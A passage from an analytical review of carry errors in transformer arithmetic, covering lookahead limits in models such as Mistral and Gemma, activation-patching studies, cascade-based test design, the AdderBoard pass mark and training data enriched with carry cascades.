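From these results Baeumel and colleagues formed a rule. For a sum of k numbers, the model looks at the digit sum tᵢ₋₁ of the next column to the right and picks its guess for the carry cᵢ at random from two values:

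⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ and ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋, with c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋

The first value is the carry out of the column on the right if no carry enters that column, and the second is the carry out if the largest possible carry enters it, which is 1 when adding two numbers. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so both values are 1 and the model correctly writes 4 in the hundreds place. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the values are 0 and 1, and the model has a 50% chance of writing 3 instead of 4.

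### How well the rule fits

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. They treat the 19 possible digit sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, which gives (18 + 0.5) / 19. But two random digits sum to 9 10% of the time, rather than one time in 19, so the rule would be right 95% of the time. The test problems all had three-digit answers, which lowers this to 94.9% if the problems were otherwise random.

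The measured accuracies for the first digit, on 5,000 sums, were:

| Model | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The correction brings the prediction closer to the results of the two weaker models, but it undermines the claim that the rule is an upper bound. Gemma-2-9B scores above even the uncorrected 97.4%, and Mistral with one example scores above the corrected figure.

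A model could beat 95% without looking any further if, instead of guessing at random, it always assumed that no carry enters a tens column whose digits sum to nine. In sums with three-digit answers, a carry enters only about 39% of these columns, so the model would be right 96.1% of the time. No rule that ignores the units can do better on such data. Mistral's 96.2% is about at this limit. Gemma-2-9B, however, made only 60 errors without an example, while a model that ignored the units would make nearly 200, so it must be using the units column in many of these sums.

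Five smaller test sets of 100 sums each, DS1 to DS5, show where the errors are. The last three columns give the accuracy on the hundreds digit:

| Set | Example | Situation | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 231 + 124 | No carry, tens below 9 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| DS2 | 236 + 125 | Units carry, tens below 9 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| DS3 | 246 + 155 | Units carry, tens sum to 9 | 77% | 94% | 68% |
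| DS4 | 252 + 163 | Tens carry by themselves | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| DS5 | 256 + 142 | No carry, tens sum to 9 | 71% | 80% | 75% |

All three models do worst on DS3 and DS5, as the rule predicts, but their accuracies on these sets also show that the units column has some effect. A model that ignored that column would predict a carry equally often in both sets. Since a carry is right in DS3 and wrong in DS5, its two accuracies would add up to 100%. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral, 174% for Gemma-2-9B and 143% for Gemma-2-2B. A lookahead of one therefore predicts well which sums are hard for these models, but it isn't a strict limit on which digits they use.

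The five sets also imply that Mistral should get about 97% of random sums right, since it made no errors on the hundreds digit in the three easy sets. It got 94%, so something other than nine-columns probably caused about half of its errors on the larger test. Its close match with the corrected prediction is partly a coincidence.

The models' wrong answers also differ from those of the small adder, which gets the lower digits right after losing a carry. For 246 + 155 = 401, a large model that starts with a 3 tends to continue with 391, not 301. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that after its first mistake, the model produces digits that keep its answer numerically close to the right one. This makes it harder to tell from a wrong answer which column caused the error.

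Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got at least 99% of every set right. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave the Llama models six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens, so the first token depends on whether the lower three columns produce a carry. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 67% of sums where the hundreds column carried by itself, but in only 48% where the carry came from the tens through a nine-column. Even in sums without carries or nine-columns, it got that digit right only 79% of the time. A lookahead limit may explain the differences between these scores, but not why all of them are low.

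### A test inside Gemma-2-9B

Baeumel and colleagues also tested the rule by activation patching. An earlier study from the same group had found MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B linked to the tens digit of the answer. The researchers ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the values of these neurons with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column carries. If the neurons signal that carry, the hundreds digit should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 such tests, the probability of the original digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

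This is good evidence that the tens neurons pass on an ordinary carry. It doesn't rule out that they also pass on information from the units, because the tens digits differ between the two sums. Patching from 347 + 255 into 347 + 251 would test that, because the tens digits sum to 9 in both and only the first has a carry from the units.

### Adding more than two numbers

When more numbers are added, carries can be larger and more column sums leave the carry uncertain. Four numbers can produce a carry of up to 3, so the rule gives only a guess whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predict that the rule gets the first digit right 87.8% of the time for four numbers, 77.3% for six and 55.5% for ten. They report that the accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models stays close to these predictions, but falls below them for eight to ten numbers. They suspect that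 the training data contained few such sums.

These predictions also treat all column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the last digit of a column sum is about equally likely to be any of the ten, however many numbers there are. The rule then has to guess with probability c_max / 10 and is wrong half of those times, so its accuracy is simply

1 − c_max / 20

This gives 85% for four numbers, 75% for six and 55% for ten. The published curve is 2 to 3 points too high for sums of up to six numbers.

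Random guessing matters more here than the choice of weights. When four numbers are added, the incoming carry is nearly always 1 or 2, so a column sum ending in 7 almost never reaches the next ten and one ending in 9 almost always does. Only sums ending in 8 are about equally likely to carry or not. A model with a lookahead of one that always picked the likelier carry would get about 94% of first digits right, not 85%. If the models really are close to the published curve, their short lookahead can't be the only reason they do so badly with several numbers, and they must also make poor use of the column they look at.

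### Attention heads for carries of different lengths

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the parts of a model that handle longer cascades. They compared sums that look alike but differ in whether a carry starts, such as 35556 + 24447 = 60003 and 35556 + 24442 = 59998. The first has a cascade of length 3. (Wang and colleagues call it 4, because they count the column where the carry starts.)

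Wang and colleagues took the information that each attention head reads from the column where the carry starts and patched it into the sum without the carry. For an ordinary carry from the next column, a single head in Mistral-7B raised the probability of the digit with the carry by about 52 percentage points. For a cascade of length 1, other heads had the largest effect, only about 2 points. In LLaMA2-7B the figures were about 32 and 4 points. They conclude that different heads process carries of different lengths. The evidence is strong for ordinary carries, but the heads they found for cascades have little influence on the answer.

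The accuracies support the same conclusion. As with DS3 and DS5, if a model can't tell whether a carry is coming, its accuracies on matching sums with and without the carry can add up to at most 100%.

| Model | Cascade length 3 | Same pattern, no carry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.0% | 80.2% | 110% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 48.2% | 44.2% | 92% |
| Gemma-7B | 80.6% | 37.3% | 118% |

For ordinary carries, the total is at least 189% for all three models. At length 3, the models can barely distinguish the two kinds of sum. Mistral usually answers as if there were no carry, while Gemma-7B usually answers as if there were one. A test with only cascades would therefore make Gemma-7B look much better at them than it is.

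Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models without training them. As the model wrote each digit, their program calculated whether a carry was coming and from which column. If one was coming, the program increased two heads' attention to that column. If not, it stopped the two heads with the most influence on ordinary carries from attending to the next column. Mistral's accuracy rose from 2.98% to 38.21% on random 20-digit sums and from 48.21% to 72.45% on ten-digit sums.

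The gain is large, but the program did the hardest part by finding the carry. The experiment shows that Mistral can often use a carry once its heads are pointed at the right column, but not that it has a working method for finding that column. For LLaMA2-7B, the paper gives two sets of results that disagree. Accuracy on ten-digit sums rises from 4.1% to 15.5% in one and from 0.04% to 3.73% in the other, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

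Even with this help, Mistral got most 20-digit sums wrong. Wang and colleagues found that missing carries were the most common error in short sums, while the main error in long sums was adding digits from different columns, which better handling of carries does not fix.

### Close carries in frontier models

Bie and colleagues at Google found the same two problems in much larger models in February 2026. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked the models to add 100 random pairs of numbers, writing only the answer for each. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

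To classify a wrong answer, Bie and colleagues looked at its first wrong digit from the left. They call the mistake a close carry error in two cases:

- The digit is 1 too high, and the correct total of the column to its right is 9.
- The digit is 1 too low, and the correct total of the column to its right is 10.

In the first case the model has added a carry that nearly occurred but didn't, and in the second it has missed a carry that only just occurred. A misalignment error is an answer whose first six digits match those of the sum you get by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places.

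Together, these two types explain 87.9% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those made by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These totals are a poor measure of carry errors alone, because the mix of the two types varies so much between models. Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Claude's misalignments were usually by three places, which is also the number of digits its number tokens hold.

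A close carry can also occur outside a nine-column. The total includes the incoming carry, so a total of 10 can come from 4 + 5 with a carry or from 5 + 5 without one. In random sums, about 19% of columns have a total of 9 or 10, but only 10% are nine-columns. Nearly half of all close carries are therefore in columns whose digits alone determine whether they produce a carry.

Bie and colleagues propose a simple account of these errors. Whenever the model reaches a close carry, it fails with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

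(1 − p)ⁿ

For example, a model gets 86% of sums with 15 close carries right if p is 1%, and 46% if p is 5%.

They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate on these sums, leaving out answers with other kinds of error. Then they counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly i successes before the first failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models were more reliable at the last close carry than predicted.

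### Random slips and blind spots

A model that makes random carry errors has some way of finding the carry but doesn't always apply it correctly. A model with a strict lookahead of 2 is missing part of the algorithm, so it fails on every sum that needs a longer lookahead unless its default guess is right.

The two faults lead to very different results on 55555 + 44446. The sum has four close carries, so a model with a slip rate of 1% gets it right about 96% of the time. An adder with a lookahead of 2 that assumes no carry in doubtful cases never gets it right.

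On random sums, however, a blind spot can look almost the same as random slips. With random digits, an adder with this lookahead fails at about one close carry in 38. Because the digits are independent, the failures are almost independent too. The number of close carries the adder gets right before its first mistake would therefore follow nearly the same formula, with p at about 2.6%, even though the adder is deterministic. The good fit that Bie and colleagues found is consistent with random slips, but it doesn't rule out a blind spot.

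Two further checks could distinguish a short lookahead from random slips. The first is to group close carry errors by the digit sum of the column to the right. An adder with a short lookahead makes no mistakes when that sum is 8 or 10, because those digits settle the carry, so frequent errors there would be evidence of slips. The second is to test many sums with the same pattern of carries, such as 55555 + 44446 and 36472 + 63529. A short lookahead would cause errors on all of them, while random slips would affect only some.

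*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication, cites work on ten-digit addition by Wen and colleagues, who found that errors cluster where the lower digits are close to producing one more carry, and that wrong digits are often off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that models adding three numbers usually represent a column's own sum correctly but get the carry wrong.

A model would behave this way if it estimated the carry from the rough size of the lower digits. The lower two columns add up to 103 in 555 + 448 and to 99 in 555 + 444, so a slightly wrong estimate could put either sum on the wrong side of 100. In longer cascades, the sum can be much closer to the boundary relative to the size of the numbers. Accuracy would then decline gradually with cascade length instead of dropping to zero at a fixed length. The partial influence of the units in Mistral and Gemma fits this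 account, though none of these studies shows that the models work this way.

Random tests can miss failures on long carry cascades. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models, without training them. In ten separate attempts, the altered models got every sum right on a test of 3,000 random sums with up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that a run of five to eight columns whose digits sum to nine can make them fail, depending on the version. A test of that size contains on average only about 0.15 cascades of length 5 or more, so a perfect score was likely despite the fault. Rivadeneira Quintero describes the procedure as exact on the test, not as proven for every input.

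### Newer models, with and without reasoning

Bie and colleagues don't state how much hidden reasoning the models could do before answering, so their results may mix direct answers with reasoned ones. Several studies from the second half of 2026 compare the two. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested open models on random sums of 5 to 35 digits. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used sums of two, four and six digits, and compared only problems for which the model finished both a direct and a reasoned answer. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a wide range of number tasks, including addition.

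| Model | Test | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Random 35-digit sums | 26% | 14% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Sums of 2, 4 and 6 digits | 86.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 | Mixed tasks with unusually long numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |

Reasoning helped in two of the three cases. It lets a model work from the units upwards and write down each carry, so a short lookahead need not limit it, but the model must still get every step right. In another condition, Qwen3-32B had to add one column at a time by a fixed procedure, and the carry it wrote down was right in 49.4% of steps, no better than always guessing the same value. Its final answers on 35-digit sums were still right 39% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the written steps alone. With high reasoning, Gemini 3 used about 21 times as many tokens, and its accuracy on shorter numbers fell from 92.5%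 to 86.4%.

Dalton also sorted the sums by their carries. Surprisingly, sums in which a carry runs through every column were the easiest group, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100% at three stages of the model's training. The hardest were sums whose digits suggest a long chain of carries that doesn't occur, at 65.6% to 73.8%. This result may reflect the choice of test problems more than the model's ability to carry. The 128 problems at each length included only 98 different ones, and one of the four-digit problems was 9999 + 1, which also appears in the model's public training data. A model can memorize that answer without being able to follow a carry through 5274 + 4726. The low scores in the other group could mean that the model tends to predict a carry when it is uncertain, as Gemma-7B does.

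Writing the answer backwards is easier and helps small models trained to do so, but it made Olmo, which has had hardly any practice with it, less accurate. Olmo's accuracy was 85.9% in the usual order and 56.9% with the units first, although Dalton used different sums for the two conditions.

The strongest models have improved at direct answers too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 gets nearly everything right on a set of arithmetic problems without visible reasoning, and 98.5% on four-digit multiplication. Those tests don't show how it would do on sums of 50 or 100 digits. There seem to be no published results on long addition for the newest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear how many of the errors Bie and colleagues found still occur.

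Models that can run code avoid the problem almost entirely. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python program for the sum, and Python adds whole numbers of any length exactly. The few remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its result.

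## Tests sorted by cascade length

A tester needs many sums with the same pattern of carries to tell a short lookahead from random errors. Random sampling almost never produces sums with long cascades, but a short program can build them by choosing the digits of each column separately.

### Building a cascade to order

Suppose the numbers have n digits and the cascade should start in column s and have length m. It fits only if s + m is at most n − 1.

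1. For column s, draw one of the 45 digit pairs that sum to 10 or more.
2. For each of the m columns above it, draw one of the ten pairs that sum to 9.
3. For the next column, if there is one, draw one of the 90 pairs that don't sum to 9. This ends the cascade.
4. For every other column, draw from the same 90 pairs, so that the sum contains no second cascade.

Each cascade also needs a matched control in which the starting column doesn't carry. The control is the same problem with one digit in column s lowered until the column sums to 8 or less. The run of nine-columns is still there, but no carry enters it. Step 1 should leave out 9 + 9, because lowering one digit can't bring that sum below 9.

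The ten-digit example below has a cascade of length 4 that starts in column 2. The control has a 1 in place of the 7 in that column.

| Column | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Second number | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Digit sum | 5 | 13 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
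| Answer | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer to the control | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

An adder with a lookahead of 3 that defaults to no carry in doubtful cases gets the control right. For the cascade, it writes 6369000353, which is a million too low, because it omits the carries into columns 6 and 7.

The digits should be random within these limits. The sum 9999999999 + 1 is a full-length cascade, but it is only one of 45 billion such cascades in ten-digit addition, and a model may have memorised it.

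### Accuracy by length

The tester then reports exact-match accuracy for each cascade length, separately for cascades and controls. The next table gives calculated results for three hypothetical ten-digit adders. The third errs at random on 1% of close carries, and its figures include only the close carries in the run of nine-columns.

| Adder | Cascades, length 1–2 | Controls, length 1–2 | Cascades, length 3–9 | Controls, length 3–9 |
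|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead 3, assumes no carry | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Lookahead 3, assumes a carry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random slips | 99–98% | 99–98% | 97–91% | 97–91% |

The second adder answers cascades of every length correctly, so its failure shows up only on the controls. A stricter score counts a pair as right only if the model answers both the cascade and its control correctly. A model whose higher digits don't depend on the starting column scores zero on this measure.

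Varying where the cascade starts is also useful, since a model may have a longer lookahead for some answer digits than for others. Ten-digit sums allow 45 combinations of start and length. With 500 cascades and 500 controls for each combination, the test has 45,000 sums. If a model gets all 500 sums of one kind right, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that kind is about 0.7%.

### Cascades that a model has hardly ever seen

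Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, ran a test of this sort on a six-layer transformer with 14 million parameters. They first trained it on 2 million sums of up to ten digits with correct answers. Then they had it answer 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained it on its own answers without checking them against the correct ones, and repeated this with longer and longer numbers.

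They tested a model that had trained on its own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. They built at least 500 sums for each maximum number of cascading carries, up to 20, where the carry runs across the whole sum. Their count includes the column where the carry starts, so 20 carries is a cascade length of 19.

A model that wrote its answers units digit first was nearly perfect at every cascade length, while one that wrote the highest digit first fell to 80% accuracy at 20 cascading carries.

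By the formula for random sums, the training data had only about a 3% chance of containing any cascade of length 8 or more, and full-length cascades are far rarer. A model does not necessarily get rare inputs wrong.

The reason is fairly clear for reversed answers. Long cascades are rare in random sums, but the steps from one column to the next are common, so a model that has learned those steps can repeat them 19 times.

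An adder that wrote the highest digit first, looked eight columns ahead and otherwise assumed no carry could not get 80% of such sums right. But Lee and colleagues report no matched controls, and a model that usually assumes a carry after a long run of columns that sum to nine, as Gemma-7B does, could also score 80%. The result shows that the model doesn't always drop a long carry, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find where the carry started.

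### A carry in every column

Other tests select sums by how much they carry. Zhao and colleagues trained separate models to add two, three and four numbers below 1,000, with the answers reversed, and tested each on three sets of unusual sums. In the "hard carry" set, all the numbers have three digits and every column produces the largest possible carry, which is 1 for two numbers, 2 for three and 3 for four. In the "edge-result" set, the answer is within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. In the third set, the numbers differ only in their last digit.

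| Test set | Example | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 999 + 999 | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Same first two digits | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Edge result | 890 + 109 | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

The hard-carry test measures something partly different from a cascade test, because sums such as 999 + 999 carry in every column but have no cascade. Of the pairs of three-digit numbers that carry in every column, 69% have no cascade, 28% have one of length 1 and only 2.7% have one of length 2. About one in eight random pairs of numbers below 1,000 carries in every column, so the two-number model's training data included many such pairs.

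The longest cascade possible in a three-digit sum has length 2. If the test sums were a random selection of those that qualify, a model that failed on every cascade of that length would score 97.3%, so this model, which scored 99.99%, must get nearly all of them right.

Only about one in 9,400 random sums of four numbers is a hard-carry sum. Accuracy may have fallen to 95.17% on these sums because they are rare, because their carries are larger, or because the model is weaker. Zhao and colleagues required only that each model score above 97% on ordinary sums, so some of the errors may be unrelated to carries.

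The edge-result set is closer to a real cascade test, at least for sums of two numbers, nearly all of which lie between 998 and 1002. About 48% of the pairs with sums in that range have a cascade of length 2. In another 38%, the tens and hundreds digits each sum to nine but receive no carry. The set includes both cascades and something like controls, although the two are not scored separately.

The two-number model made errors on about 2% of this set, roughly 200 times its error rate on hard carries. Cascades don't easily explain this, because it got almost every length-2 cascade in the hard-carry set right. More of the errors probably came from sums such as 890 + 109, where a carry looks likely but never starts, or from sums in which one number has fewer than three digits. Dalton found a similar pattern in Olmo. Separate scores for answers below 1,000 and answers of 1,000 or more would largely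 show which sums caused the errors.

### Failures that only look like carry failures

A model can also fail a cascade test for reasons that have nothing to do with carries. This is a particular danger when the test uses longer numbers than the training data did. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated several such causes. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain.)

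Shintani trained a one-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written with leading zeros and with the highest digit first. A column can hold 100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes 200 possible cases, and the training data included every one. Five sets of test sums then added one difficulty at a time:

| Test set | Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
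| Two-digit sums | 49 + 07 = 056 | None |
| The same sums in a three-digit layout | 049 + 007 = 0056 | Layout |
| Three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | 241 + 320 = 0561 | Real hundreds digits |
| Three-digit sums, carry into the hundreds | 289 + 173 = 0462 | A carry into the hundreds |
| Three-digit sums, carry into the thousands | 782 + 289 = 1071 | A carry out of the top column |

The model got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% of the same sums when each number was padded with a leading zero. The padding added no new carries, so the model failed on longer numbers even without them. With four other ways of representing position, it got at most 0.06% of the padded sums right. Adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 59%.

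Even then, the model failed on every real three-digit sum without a carry into the hundreds. In the training data, the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1, because two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198. Shintani found that the model treated that position as a signal for a carry. For 241 + 320, such a model would favour 0 over the correct 5.

To check this, Shintani added training examples aimed at the hundreds digit, and trained another model with the same number of duplicate examples instead. With the targeted examples, the model got the top two digits right in 69% of the sums without a carry into the hundreds, but the whole answer right in only 3%, because it now usually got the lower digits wrong. The model with duplicates stayed at zero. Adding examples that showed the lower digits together with the correct higher ones raised accuracy to 54% on sums without a carry into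 the hundreds, 70% on sums with one, and 59% on sums with a carry into the thousands.

So the sums with a carry into the hundreds were easier than those without. Someone who had tested this model only on three-digit cascades would have seen a very low score and might well have blamed the carries. But Shintani's sets can't measure cascades themselves, because if the sums are otherwise random, only about one in eleven of those with a carry into the hundreds has a carry that passed through a nine-column in the tens.

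Shintani also shows that a random split of the two-digit sums would have tested little. A simple program that memorises the column cases in 80% of the sums gets all of the other 20% right. It scored zero on a split that held out sums with sustained carries, but the training part of that split contained none of the column cases that the held-out sums needed. A model that fails there may therefore lack those cases rather than the ability to chain them.

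A cascade test should use numbers of the same length and layout as those in the training data wherever possible. Testers should first check that the model can do ordinary sums in that format.

### AdderBoard and its pass mark

AdderBoard (2026) ranks transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers by their number of parameters, smallest first. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Lee's co-authors, maintains the board. He started it after giving the task to two AI coding agents. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people soon built much smaller models, and the board lists a trained one with 62 parameters and another with 10 parameters set by hand.

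Entries must use self-attention and write the answer one token at a time. The program that runs the model must be generic, with no addition logic, but entrants may choose the input format, including reversed digits. To qualify, a model needs at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. The pairs come from a fixed, published random seed, so anyone can generate the test.

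The verification script adds ten edge cases, which Papailiopoulos describes as boundary values and maximum carry chains. The rules set no separate requirement for them. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a related contest by an investment firm, with the same mix of ten edge cases and 10,000 random pairs, and scores all 10,010 together. A model that failed every edge case and nothing else would score 99.9% there and pass easily. (Paradigm gives the pass mark both as 99% and as 9,900 correct answers, which is really 98.9%.)

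An adder with a short lookahead can also pass. The next table shows the expected results for adders that assume no carry when the carry is uncertain. The last column shows the results if they also fail all ten edge cases.

| Lookahead | Expected errors in 10,000 random sums | Accuracy on random sums | Accuracy on all 10,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 357 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 31 | 99.69% | 99.6% |
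| 4 | 2.7 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.998% | 99.9% |

A model needs a lookahead of at least 3 to pass, and with 3 it passes comfortably even if it gets every edge case wrong. It could therefore qualify and still fail on every cascade of length 3 or more.

In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, the physicist Ziming Liu considered taking advantage of this, which he called "somewhat hacking the 99% target". His proposed design combines three neighbouring columns with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and he expected it to reach 99.5%. The three columns are the answer's own column and the two below it, so the design has a lookahead of 2. That gets about 99.5% of single digits right but only 96.4% of whole answers, so the design would miss the 99% target and would need a fourth column. The network Liu actually trained has two such stages in a row, so it can use up to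 four lower columns.

Some scores on the board match what a short lookahead would produce. One trained model with 777 parameters scores 99.69%, and another with 491 parameters scores 99.97%. Random errors could also give these scores, and a model that writes the units digit first doesn't need to look ahead. Sorting the wrong answers by cascade length would show which explanation is right. The first model made about 31 errors, so sorting them would take a few minutes.

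The edge cases matter more for the many entries with perfect scores. An adder with a lookahead of 5 would get all 10,000 random sums right in about four tests out of five, so only the edge cases would be likely to reveal its errors. Some entrants prepare for long carries. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) added extra long-carry examples to the training data of a 57-parameter model that got all 10,010 sums right. But there are only ten edge cases. Even if all ten were randomly chosen full-length cascades, ten correct answers would leave a 95% upper limit of about 31% on the failure rate for such sums.

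## Training data with more cascades

Long cascades almost never occur in random sums, so an obvious remedy is to add more of them to the training data. Some researchers balance the number of carries, while others choose digits that form cascades. Both methods give a model more practice with carrying, but balancing carries adds very few long cascades.

### Balancing the number of carries

Lee and colleagues used rejection sampling to balance the number of carries in their training set. They drew random three-digit sums, counted the carries in each, and kept a sum only if the set still needed one with that number of carries. About 70% of random three-digit sums have one or two carries, 17% have none and 14% have three, so collecting 2,500 sums with three carries takes about 18,000 draws.

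They also added more short numbers, because only one random sum in 10,000 adds two single-digit numbers. The final set of 10,000 sums contained all 100 sums of single-digit numbers, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect by training their six-layer model on three datasets and testing it on random sums. They padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the answers with the most significant digit first.

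| Training data | All sums | No carries | 1 carry | 2 carries | 3 carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.74% | 95.88% | 98.61% | 98.74% | 94.98% |
| Balanced by number length | 98.13% | 98.87% | 98.64% | 98.13% | 95.93% |
| Balanced by carries | 98.29% | 98.38% | 97.56% | 99.02% | 98.22% |

With random training data, the model did worst on sums with no carries or three carries, the two rarest groups. The carry-balanced set seems to have been balanced by length as well, since it gave exactly the same scores on one-digit and two-digit sums as the length-balanced set. So the difference between the last two rows is probably due to the carries.

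Balancing the carries raised accuracy on three-carry sums by 2.3 points, but it also raised the error rate on one-carry sums from 1.36% to 2.44%. One-carry sums are the most common in a random test, and balancing cuts their share of the training data from about 36% to 25%. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.16 points. The table has one score per training set, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

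### Why balancing adds few cascades

A full-length cascade in a three-digit sum always produces three carries, but only about one three-carry sum in thirty contains one. A column that receives a carry sends one on with probability 0.55, of which nine-columns account for 0.10, so the share is

(0.10 / 0.55)² ≈ 3.3%

If three-carry sums make up a quarter of the data, about 0.83% of sums have a full-length cascade, compared with 0.45% in random data. The share of sums with a cascade of any length rises from 9% to 11.6%.

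The scores by carry count give only a lower bound on the models' accuracy on these cascades. The model trained on carry-balanced data got 1.78% of three-carry sums wrong. Since about 3.3% of those sums contain a full-length cascade, it must have got nearly half of these cascades right, and may have got them all right. The model trained on random data got 5.02% of three-carry sums wrong, so it could have failed on every full-length cascade.

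For longer numbers, balancing carries multiplies the number of full-length cascades by more, but they remain rare. If n-digit sums with 0 to n carries all have equal shares, the share with a full-length cascade is

(0.10 / 0.55)ⁿ⁻¹ / (n + 1)

For five digits this gives 0.018%, four times the share in random data. For ten digits it gives about one sum in 50 million, which is 44 times the random share, but a training run of a few million sums would still probably contain none.

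Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) used this method in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained models to multiply four-digit numbers and adjusted the data so that every carry count from 0 to 7 was well represented.

### Building cascades into the data

In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, which they retitled in 2026, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) left 40% of the training questions random. They modified the rest, partly by making a random subset of columns sum to 9. The company Thoughtworks followed this recipe for *Arithmetic SoRL Data*, a public dataset of six-digit problems, and gives the share of changed columns as 40%.

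If each column of a modified sum has a 40% chance of being changed, it is a nine-column with probability 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46. It carries by itself with probability 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. The chance that a cascade of length at least m starts in a given column, with at least m columns above it, is then

0.27 × 0.46ᵐ

Each extra column makes a cascade about half as likely, compared with a tenth as likely in random sums. The next table compares random six-digit sums with the enriched mixture, including the 40% of its questions that are random. The shares Thoughtworks gives agree with the calculation.

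| Longest cascade | Random sums | Enriched data, calculated | Enriched data, Thoughtworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 26% | about 26% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 9.5% | about 9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.3% | about 3% |
| 4 | 0.0086% | 1.1% | about 1% |
| 5 | 0.00045% | 0.33% | under 0.5% |

(Thoughtworks counts the column where the carry starts, so it gives the longest cascade as 6.)

This enrichment makes full-length cascades about 740 times as common in six-digit data. Balancing the number of carries would make them only about six times as common.

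### Failures per million

Quirke and colleagues trained a series of models with three attention heads per layer and tested each on a million addition questions:

| Digits | Layers | Training steps | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 30,000 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 15,000 and 40,000 | 0 for both models |
| 6 | 2 | 15,000 to 40,000 | 2 for one model, 0 for three others |
| 7 to 10 | 2 | 40,000 to 45,000 | 0 for each model |
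| 11 | 2 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 60,000 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 80,000 | 10 |

The two-layer models, except the 14-digit one, did far better than the one-layer model. The 14-digit model failed 199 times and may have needed more training. The 15-digit model trained for 20,000 more steps, reached a much lower loss and failed only 10 times, so number length alone can't explain the 14-digit model's failures.

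What these results show about cascades depends on whether the test questions were random or deliberately included more cascades. Quirke and colleagues don't say which they used, but the one-layer model's low error rate suggests the questions were random.

If the two-layer models had the same kind of test, their scores are strong evidence that enrichment did little harm to ordinary sums. They say much less about long cascades:

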